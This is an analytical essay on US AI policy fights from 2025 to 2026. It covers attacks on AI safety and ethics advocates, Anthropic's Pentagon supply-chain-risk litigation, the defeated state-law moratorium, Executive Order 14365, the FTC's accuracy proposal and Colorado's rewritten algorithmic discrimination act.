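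Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had helped write the Action Plan, made the charge more political by arguing that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally allied themselves with the left and were angry at losing influence. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) also quotes him accusing an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to "sneak in" national rules through California.

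In November Sacks used a similar name, the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He claimed that Americans distrusted AI because a few rich effective altruists had paid for a campaign to scare them. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he cited as evidence a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He also relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk from AI to a small group of donors.

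These attacks were mostly about lobbying and money, while the "woke AI" order was about model outputs. James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, connected the two in *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, an opinion piece written after the Action Plan. He called effective altruism "a woke crusade against American tech and energy", citing the movement's concern for all of humanity, which he likened to communism, and its supposed softness towards China. The article contains nothing about DEI or biased models. By this point, "woke" could simply mean left-wing and in favour of slowing AI down.

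### How good is the accelerationist case?

The strongest version of the argument is that people who build a system to control AI cannot choose who will run it later. To stop a model from helping with biological weapons, a company needs people to define forbidden topics, software to detect them and some willingness to listen to officials. Once those are in place, adding a political topic takes little extra work. An agency that licenses models would have even more leverage, because it could delay a release until the company changed the model's answers, without any legislature voting to restrict speech. None of this requires a conspiracy, and the safety advocates who designed the system might be completely sincere.

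Sacks made a parallel argument about competition in March 2026, after leaving his post as AI adviser. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative site, quotes him saying that Anthropic wanted companies to get permission from Washington before releasing models or selling chips. He argued that this would protect large companies from new entrants, whatever Anthropic's motives.

I find both arguments hard to dismiss as arguments against licensing.

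They count less against California's SB 53, the law Sacks was complaining about in October 2025, which requires leading AI companies to be more transparent but does not make them wait for permission. Trump's order also supports the worry about control. His administration took disclosure practices and bias tests that others had developed and used them to enforce its own idea of neutrality.

The claim that bias work and safety work are one project is a further step, and it depends on what they share.

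The claim is strongest on technique. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it with examples and feedback. People or other models compare possible answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The same process can teach a model to refuse to help a poisoner, to avoid slurs and to describe both sides of the abortion debate. Vought's memorandum accordingly lists safety filters, red-teaming and bias tests together.

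But developers also use this process to make a model truthful or neutral, so a company could not meet Trump's two conditions by skipping it. Much of each camp's work also has nothing to do with a chatbot's answers, such as protecting a model's weights from theft or checking whether a hiring program rejects too many older applicants. Andreessen's concession about terrorists also gives him a reason to want models to refuse some requests.

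Sacks complained that Anthropic had hired the "Biden AI team", and Erwin wrote that a fellow funded by effective altruists had devised Senator Richard Blumenthal's proposal to license AI developers. These accounts fit Bordelon's earlier reporting on fellows in Congress and give some support to Krishnan's claim about the left. But they show links between safety advocates and Democrats, not between safety advocates and the ethics camp. In 2023, critics who wanted more attention to present harms complained about those same fellows.

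Weiss-Blatt lists Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX, among the safety camp's donors. She considers Open Philanthropy by far the largest source of money and calls the movement top-down. Her criticism is reasonable, since the safety camp does depend on few donors. But it does not connect the camp to DAIR, whose early funders included the Ford and MacArthur foundations.

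The money is also a poor explanation for public distrust. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the issues the billionaires talk about. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support his point.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the administration's quarrel with Anthropic moved from social media to military contracts. The company refused to drop its limits on using its Claude models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Trump also called the company "woke", although neither limit had anything to do with race or gender. Surveillance is one of the ethics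 camp's oldest concerns, so the administration was now penalizing a safety-minded company for a limit that both camps had reason to support.

Anthropic sued in two courts over two different legal rules and got different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had acted illegally. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she found that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticizing them and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its model.

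On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and did not dispute Lin's conclusions. But ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges thought the legal question depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also rejected the company's free-speech and due-process claims.

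Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant to let the government blacklist a contractor for honestly and openly enforcing its restrictions.

The majority's reasoning resembles the best version of the censorship argument, which holds that a developer that can restrict its model has power over whoever relies on it, however good the developer's intentions. Henderson objects that being open about restrictions matters, because a customer who knows about a restriction can negotiate or buy elsewhere. Trump's "woke AI" order had itself allowed vendors to comply through disclosure, though it left room for exceptions in national security systems.

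The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government, and Lin's ruling remained in effect. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The dispute soon affected other vendors. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, released a draft contract clause shortly after the break with Anthropic. The draft would have given the government a license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The law firm Baker Botts concluded that it would override vendors' safety policies. The draft also barred models from favoring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". It was unusual for a single official text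 to target both developers' safety policies and the ethics camp's work on bias.

After companies objected, GSA published a much narrower version in June. It limits the government's license to each contract's purposes and drops the reference to diversity, but keeps the neutrality rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). So within a few months, lobbying by contractors ended the most explicit attempt to treat "woke AI" and "doomers" as one problem.

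### Why single out the safety camp?

Sacks's decision to target safety advocates puzzled some observers. In autumn 2025, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, described them as perhaps the least left-wing and most pro-technology of the tech right's opponents. People who worry about jobs or children's mental health often want much broader restrictions on AI.

He argues that the tech right attacked safety advocates because doing so carried little political risk. The tech right had influence in the White House but few voters of its own, so it had to avoid a fight with other Republicans. Powerful Republican lawmakers cared about jobs and child safety, but none of them was an effective altruist.

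Leicht does not discuss the attack on "woke AI", but the same logic may explain it. A Republican senator had little to gain by defending DEI. If so, the two camps became targets together because neither had anyone in the governing party to defend it, regardless of whether they had worked together.

Leicht mentions two other explanations, a feud within Silicon Valley and the safety movement's own mistakes, including hasty political alliances. Some evidence supports both. Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, publicly endorsed Sacks's side of the quarrel, and Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". A simpler explanation is that Anthropic was a political obstacle. It had repeatedly opposed a federal ban on state AI laws and was the only major AI company to support SB 53. This explains better than Leicht's theory why Sacks attacked Anthropic in particular, and why he did so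 just after California passed the law.

Leicht was also arguing for a deal between safety advocates and the tech right, and a deal looks easier to reach if the hostility is tactical. His theory does not explain much about the Pentagon dispute, which began with a disagreement over what the military could do with Claude.

### How the two camps responded

The safety camp mostly tried to show that it was nonpartisan. On October 21, 2025, Amodei published a statement disputing "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies and said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the country should maximize AI's helpful uses and minimize its harmful ones. In November, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that leaders "across the political spectrum" shared the organization's view of AI's risks and that the work it funded was nonpartisan. Neither statement defended the researchers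 whom Trump's July order had targeted.

Governments led the change from "safety" to "security". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the American institute changed its name. The new term suited advocates who worked on cyberattacks and biological weapons better than those who worked on discrimination, which is hard to describe as a security threat. But because officials chose the names, the change is weak evidence that safety advocates were deliberately abandoning ethics advocates.

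Reid Hoffman, whose firm had by his account invested in Anthropic, offered the most prominent defense of the company. He called it "one of the good guys" and criticized other laboratories for disregarding "safety and societal impact" and for bots that "sometimes go full-fascist". His comments came closer than Amodei's statement to defending both camps' concerns, but they also let Sacks change the subject to Hoffman's funding of legal attacks on Trump.

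On the ethics side, Merve Hickok, who works on AI ethics and policy, objected in March 2026 that Vought's memorandum let vendors evaluate themselves and did too little to scrutinize existing contracts (Hickok, 2026). Safety advocates make a similar complaint about companies that test their own models, but Hickok was writing about government purchasing, not defending the "doomers".

Nolan and Roytburg quote no one from the ethics camp defending Anthropic or effective altruism. Two news articles are not enough to show that the camp was silent, since the reporters may not have asked. But the camp had good reasons to stay out of the dispute. Anthropic was a large AI company of the kind DAIR wanted to regulate, and the philanthropists under attack had paid for those congressional fellows.

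## The federal attempts to block state AI laws

AI ethics and AI safety advocates did little to defend each other from insults, but both had come to depend on state governments for binding rules on AI companies. In May 2025, House Republicans tried to ban every state from enforcing its AI laws for ten years. Both camps fought the ban, sometimes in the same letters, and the Senate rejected it. The administration has since tried other ways to block state AI laws, one of which mostly threatens laws that the ethics camp supports.

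### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

The idea came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. In May 2024 he proposed a "learning period moratorium", during which states would hold off on regulating AI while Congress worked out national rules. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz asked for some form of preemption when the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan.

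Common Dreams' *140+ Groups Oppose House GOP's Sweeping Ban on State AI Regulation* reports that Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky added a moratorium to Trump's tax and spending bill shortly before a committee took it up. The moratorium would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, apart from general laws that also cover AI. It included no federal rules to replace the state and local ones. The House passed the bill by one vote on May 22. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium, and said afterwards that she would have voted no if she had known.

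CalMatters (2025) reported that 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016. The moratorium threatened 20 California laws and 30 proposals before the state's legislature.

In the Senate, this kind of budget bill needs only a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but under the Byrd rule it may not contain provisions that have too little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on $500 million in new grants from the federal broadband program, so that a state that took the money could not enforce its AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who applies the Byrd rule, accepted this, which surprised experienced lobbyists.

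A state that took any of the new money would put its entire share of the program's existing $42.5 billion at risk. Obsolete calculates that broadband money equaled 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's. So the offer would have been hardest to refuse in poor, rural states, many of them Republican, although supporters of the moratorium mostly complained about California and New York. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes how quickly opponents warned that the full $42.5 billion was in danger, which brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian.

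### Joint letters and separate campaigns

The consumer group Demand Progress organized a letter to House leaders, which more than 140 organizations signed on May 19. The National Consumer Law Center's copy, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), lists DAIR, the research institute Data & Society, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the service workers' union SEIU alongside Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode, two groups that campaign for AI safeguards. The letter is mostly about hiring, housing, health care and policing, but one sentence covers unfair rents, civil-rights violations and "the production of biological weapons".

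DAIR's name under that sentence is notable because its founders had objected to much of the talk about AI catastrophe two years earlier. The signers also admitted that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the bill. A month later, largely the same groups told the Senate that "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable" (Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025)).

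But Demand Progress, which organized the coalition, belongs to neither camp. Most of the signers were unions, artists' associations, climate campaigners and consumer groups. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Alliance for Secure AI, three of the more prominent safety organizations, signed neither letter.

Encode, which has ties to the safety camp, provides better evidence of joint action. With Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance, it led a separate coalition of 77 organizations, which Common Sense Media (2025) announced on May 21. Their letter was about children and named sexualized AI companions and social media algorithms, as well as protections for whistleblowers, which safety advocates also want. Encode therefore helped lead a campaign about present harms, but its partners were children's advocates, not the researchers who had quarreled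 with the safety camp in 2023.

Most other groups campaigned separately toward the same goal. In June the Leadership Conference sent senators its own letter from more than 50 civil-rights organizations, including the NAACP and Color Of Change, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). The organizations warned that a freeze would end state efforts to address AI's problems, including algorithmic bias.

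Safety groups addressed a different audience from civil-rights groups. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the Alliance for Secure AI was preparing advertisements for Newsmax and Fox News's streaming service to remind conservatives that Cruz had once worried about superhuman AI "going rogue". ARI lobbied Congress on states' rights and consumer protection. The Future of Life Institute had Jason Van Beek, a Senate aide for two decades who had worked on the 2004 campaign of John Thune, now the majority leader. Neither the Alliance for Secure AI nor a civil-rights group would have gained much by using the other's message, whether about rogue AI or biased landlords.

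Anthropic also opposed the moratorium. In the New York Times, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" because it would stop the states from acting without setting a federal policy. His objection left room to support a moratorium if Congress paired it with a federal policy.

### The Republican rebellion

Republican state officials had their own laws to defend. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, organized a letter from 17 Republican governors opposing the moratorium. At least 37 state attorneys general from both parties (40 by Obsolete's count) and more than 260 state lawmakers also objected, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*.

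Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected to the moratorium on practical grounds. It would have undone laws her legislature had just passed to protect children from AI, and, as she told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Texas lawmakers would not meet again for two years.

In Washington, the most determined Republican opponents were Senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Ron Johnson and Marsha Blackburn. Hawley distrusted the large technology companies, and Paul said he would support an amendment to remove the moratorium. Greene threatened to vote against the whole bill if it came back to the House with the moratorium in it. She mostly talked about states' rights but also refused to vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the *Terminator* films.

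Cruz tried to win over Blackburn, who had worked for years on online child safety and represents Tennessee, whose ELVIS Act bans using AI to copy a musician's voice without consent. On June 29 the two senators announced a compromise that would shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt state laws on child safety, people's names and likenesses, and unfair or deceptive business practices.

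But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, as Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) explains. A law written specifically for AI chatbots burdens AI more than it burdens anything else, so a company could have challenged the laws that Blackburn wanted to save. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) called the new text worse for the public than the old one.

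The deal lasted about a day. Nguyen reconstructs what followed in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. On Monday morning Cruz seemed to have the votes. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, persuaded Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to devote part of his show *War Room* to what they called an "AI amnesty" for technology companies. Davis claims that 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon also phoned Blackburn to promise her his audience's support.

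At about eight that evening Blackburn announced that the compromise was unacceptable. An hour later she and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, filed an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, joined them. Trump, whom Davis had urged to stay out of it, said nothing in public. Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 for the amendment, and even Cruz supported it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium.

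The result was closer than that score makes it look. By Nguyen's count, the Senate was split 50–50 until Collins changed sides. Neil Chilson, a prominent supporter of the moratorium, said that once Republican leaders knew they had lost, they arranged a unanimous vote to reunite the party. Chilson had an obvious reason to play down the defeat, but in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on the safety side, accepts his account.

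### Which objection changed the outcome?

Bannon and Davis took credit, and Republican staffers and Van Beek at the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that the two men had earned it. But Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had talked her out of the deal. IAPP's *A view from DC* points instead to a letter in which 130 organizations warned that the clause about burdens could doom state child-safety laws. Cruz would not remove the clause, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal. TIME (2025) also attributes her reversal mainly to criticism from child-safety advocates.

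These accounts can all be partly right. The child-safety groups gave Blackburn a specific reason to reject the text, which matches her public statement that it could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Bannon could promise that Trump's voters would not punish her for doing so. Even Thierer, who was on the opposing side, said in the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) that hostility to Big Tech was the "differentiating factor" among Republicans.

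Neither camp's central concern seems to have influenced many Republican votes. Mowshowitz complains that hardly anyone mentioned catastrophic risk in the debate, though he assumes it mattered in the background. Greene's remark about Skynet was a rare exception.

The issue of discrimination may even have helped the moratorium's supporters, because Cruz's part of the party saw state laws against biased algorithms as a reason for the moratorium. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Cruz, speaking on the Senate floor, blamed his defeat partly on "radical left-wing groups" that wanted to "use blue state regulations to mandate woke AI", but did not mention the Republican governors.

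The civil-rights groups and unions had more influence with Democrats, and the few Republican rebels could not have changed anything without nearly all of the Democrats' 47 votes. Obsolete found that advocates worked hard to secure all 47. It is hard to say how much the advocates were needed, because Democrats had plenty of reasons to vote against a provision in Trump's main bill.

### Why the moratorium was easy to oppose together

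The moratorium would have blocked Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had just passed to regulate the most powerful AI models. It would also have blocked laws against sexual deepfakes and AI imitations of singers. Because it threatened all of these laws at once, its opponents did not have to decide which mattered most.

The opponents also didn't have to draft anything. People who want to pass an AI law have to agree on whom it covers, what the auditors test and who can sue, while those who want to stop one only need to vote no and can have completely different reasons. Mowshowitz similarly argues that opponents of a bad bill may honestly use whatever objections will persuade people, while supporters of a good bill have to explain what it is for.

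A narrower ban would have been a harder test of the alliance between AI safety advocates and civil-rights groups. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, had suggested a moratorium only on state laws about developing frontier models, until the country had national standards. That would have blocked the safety advocates' bills but left alone most of the laws that civil-rights groups cared about. The two camps might still have fought it together, but the civil-rights groups would have been doing so mostly to help the safety advocates. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise also shows how exemptions can divide opponents. It won over Blackburn, the moratorium's loudest Republican critic, for a day, and might have kept her support if the exemptions had been sound.

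### The defense bill and Executive Order 14365

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. Representative Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii promised that Democrats would block the bill if it included preemption, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025).

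Demand Progress revived its coalition, this time with more than 250 organizations, including parents' groups, unions, artists and environmentalists (Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025)). Hawley and Bannon again opposed a ban from the right. Congress did not enact one.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that are unconstitutional, already preempted or otherwise unlawful. He told the Commerce Department to publish a list of state laws that conflict with his policy, and to deny states with such laws the broadband program money that does not go toward building networks.

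Apart from the lawsuits, the president was using two of Cruz's ideas. He named state regulation as the problem and made the loss of broadband grants the penalty. But he didn't have a statute, which was the most important part of the moratorium. A state willing to lose the money could keep enforcing its law until a judge ruled against it.

Trump also asked Sacks and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft was to spare state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The first exemption was a sensible response to the defeat in July, since Cruz's deal had collapsed over child safety. Laws on discrimination and frontier models were not exempt. The exemptions applied only to the proposed legislation, so they did not limit the task force or protect states' broadband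 grants.

They did not satisfy conservative critics either. Hawley and Florida Governor Ron DeSantis both objected to the order, according to *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026).

Among the groups that had signed the 2025 letters, EPIC made the most sustained legal case against the order. Four days after the signing, its president, Alan Butler, wrote that Trump had no authority "to 'eliminate' state laws or to ban state AI regulation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress could have overridden the states but had just declined to. The task force can still argue in court that a particular state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The Justice Department joined xAI in suing over Colorado's law, but Colorado replaced that law before any court ruled.

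### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Trump's order gave the FTC 90 days to explain how that prohibition preempts state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). On July 1, 2026, almost four months after the deadline, the commissioners voted 2–0 to publish a proposed policy statement and ask for comments.

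Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC would pursue companies that steer a system toward an undisclosed goal instead of the one users asked for or could reasonably expect. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that this would count as deception even if the hidden goal was to comply with anti-discrimination law. The FTC therefore argues that a state cannot require such steering, because federal law forbids it. As an example, the FTC (2026) cites Colorado's AI Act, which Colorado had already replaced by then, and calls such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

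The FTC reasonably starts from the premise that a company misleads its customers if it advertises neutral answers while secretly promoting a cause. The problem is that the FTC then treats a biased system's output as the truth that a state wants to distort.

The health-care algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need is a good counterexample, because predicting need instead would make it both fairer and more accurate. Fairness and accuracy do sometimes conflict, for example if a lender's model predicts defaults slightly better by using zip codes that closely track race. In that case the state is limiting what the lender may do with a prediction, as discrimination law has done for decades, without requiring anyone to lie to the customer.

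The emphasis on secrecy also weakens the case for preemption. If a company can avoid deception by telling users that it adjusts its system to comply with a state law, it can obey both the state and the FTC.

In its comments of July 31, EPIC (2026) argued that the FTC had not shown why obeying a consumer-protection law would deceive consumers, and that the agency has no power to preempt state law. The second objection is more fundamental because it would hold even if the FTC were right about deception.

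The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, joined a comment that went further, arguing that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough (EFF, 2026). The comment also argues that the proposal's vague terms would invite officials to pressure companies informally, as House Republicans had accused Biden's White House of doing.

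The FTC also has no test for telling a deliberate distortion from an honest mistake, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*. This matters because AI systems often give different answers to the same question.

At the end of November 2026, the statement was still a proposal, and no court had ruled on its legal theory. But it may already make state legislators hesitate to sponsor bills on AI bias.

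The FTC's theory gives the safety camp much less to worry about. Laws on frontier models mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and a company can do both without changing its models' answers. The moratorium had threatened EPIC's and Encode's priorities equally, whereas this theory leaves the ethics camp with most of the legal risk. EPIC's strongest objection is that only Congress can preempt these laws. That objection offers no protection if Congress acts, and members of both parties have since drafted bills that would trade state powers for federal safety rules.

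## State laws against algorithmic discrimination

The Colorado law that the FTC used as its example of state interference never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. Two years later he signed a replacement that keeps most of the original's rights for individuals but no longer requires companies to look for discrimination. Meanwhile, Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas passed a law that covers only intentional discrimination. Advocates of regulation did better in California, with a narrower rule about firing workers.

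### How Colorado's 2024 act worked

Colorado senators introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, and both chambers had passed it by May 8, four weeks later, according to the General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). National Law Review notes that it made Colorado the first state with broad restrictions on private companies' use of AI.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" systems, defined as those that made a "consequential decision" or were a substantial factor in one. Consequential decisions were those with a significant effect on whether, or on what terms, someone got education, a job, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help. A system was a "substantial factor" if its output helped with the decision and was capable of changing it, which was a fairly low bar. A program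 that ranked job applicants for a manager could therefore count, even if the manager made the final decision.

The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition included impact, the discrimination did not have to be intentional. The word "unlawful" tied the definition to other discrimination law, so an unequal result was not automatically a violation. The definition did not cover private clubs, companies testing their own systems for bias, or the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity. The Justice Department later attacked the diversity exception.

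Developers and deployers both had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. As in negligence law, a company was responsible for failing to take sensible precautions, not for every bad outcome. A company that followed the act's detailed procedures was presumed to have used reasonable care, although the attorney general could still try to prove otherwise.

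Those procedures required a developer to tell deployers what kinds of data it had used in training, what the system's limits were and how it had tested for discrimination. A deployer had to run a risk-management program and complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment had to analyze the risk of discrimination and describe what the company had done about it. A developer or deployer had 90 days to tell the attorney general after finding that its system had discriminated.

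The act also gave rights to the people affected by these decisions. A deployer had to tell them about the system before making a decision about them. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to give the main reasons and the sources of the data, let them correct mistakes, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

Only the attorney general could enforce these duties, though people could still sue under older discrimination laws. The attorney general could demand a company's impact assessment, but the public could not get it through an open-records request. A company had a defense if it found a violation, for example through red-teaming, fixed it, and otherwise followed a recognized standard such as NIST's risk framework.

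The law was less strict than its critics sometimes suggested. Companies would have assessed themselves, and the law did not require an outside auditor, set a numerical test for bias or ban any system. Still, every large employer and landlord that used such software would have had to check whether it discriminated, which most had never been required to do.

### Two years of delay and a lawsuit

When Polis signed the act, he urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. He and Attorney General Phil Weiser, both Democrats, worried that differing state rules would hold back the technology sector, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Lawmakers tried several times to amend the act but could agree only on delaying its effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

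In the fall of 2025, Polis convened a working group. The legislature eventually adopted the group's framework largely intact, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026).

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found in *Regulating AI* that 31 states had set up committees like this one and that 18 had published reports. When they coded the reports for benefits and risks, they found that benefits consistently got more emphasis and that discussions of risk tended to be cursory. But they also cite earlier research in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws. A committee therefore doesn't necessarily prevent regulation, although Colorado's did produce a weaker law.

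Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the act had applied to anyone. It argued that the act violated the First Amendment by compelling speech and discriminating between viewpoints, and the Commerce Clause, which limits how far a state can burden interstate business. The compelled-speech claim had some basis, since the act required developers to publish statements about how they managed discrimination risks. The viewpoint claim looks weaker. The act exempted chatbots that answer questions under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless someone used them in consequential decisions, so it mostly did not cover what xAI's chatbot Grok told ordinary users about race.

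On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI act, on xAI's side. It had never before intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said it was illegal to make AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to MLex's *US DOJ joins xAI lawsuit challenging Colorado AI law* (2026).

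The argument about diversity was easier to make, because the exception treated efforts to help some groups more leniently than efforts to exclude them, and courts are suspicious of laws that do this. The argument about disparate impact reached much further. The act covered only impacts that were already unlawful, so a ruling that it was unconstitutional to make companies prevent them would put a good deal of older civil-rights law in doubt. Trump had already told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but a president can revoke an order like that, whereas a constitutional ruling would be harder to undo and would also bind the states.

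No court decided these questions before Colorado changed the law. On April 27, a federal court issued a temporary restraining order that blocked enforcement during the case (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A Senate committee took up the replacement bill on May 5 (Colorado General Assembly, *Bill Summary for SB26-189*, 2026), and Polis signed it on May 14.

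Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to growing concern about overregulation, citing Trump's campaign against state AI laws and the European Union's delay of its own AI Act as signs of it. But the push for changes began before Trump's campaign. Polis wanted them eight months before Trump returned to office, and he convened the working group months before xAI sued. The lawsuit probably made a deal more urgent without determining its terms.

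The removal of the diversity exception is also weaker evidence of surrender than it seems. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes that the rewrite omits this provision, which the Justice Department had challenged. But the provision was an exception to the definition of algorithmic discrimination, so it served no purpose once lawmakers deleted that definition.

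### A rejected tenant under both laws

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision in one of seven areas, including the lease of a home.

Suppose a Denver landlord with 60 employees buys software that scores rental applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting anyone below 50. The landlord turns down an applicant who scores 42. The software has wrongly matched her with the eviction record of another woman who has the same name. It also weighs old debts so heavily that it recommends rejecting Black applicants far more often than white applicants who are just as likely to pay their rent.

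| Stage | 2024 act | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Before the landlord uses the software | The vendor explains how it tested for discrimination; the landlord runs a risk program and assesses the risk of discrimination every year | The vendor describes intended uses, training data and known limits; the landlord has no assessment to complete |
| Before the decision | The landlord tells applicants about the software and its purpose | The landlord tells applicants about the software, for which a prominent link or posted notice is enough |
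| After the rejection | Main reasons, sources of data, a chance to correct errors, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible | An explanation within 30 days; on request, a way to correct errors, and human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| If the landlord finds that the software discriminated | A report to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
| If the landlord has fewer than 50 employees | Exempt from the program and assessment under certain conditions | The same duties as a larger landlord |
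| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem |

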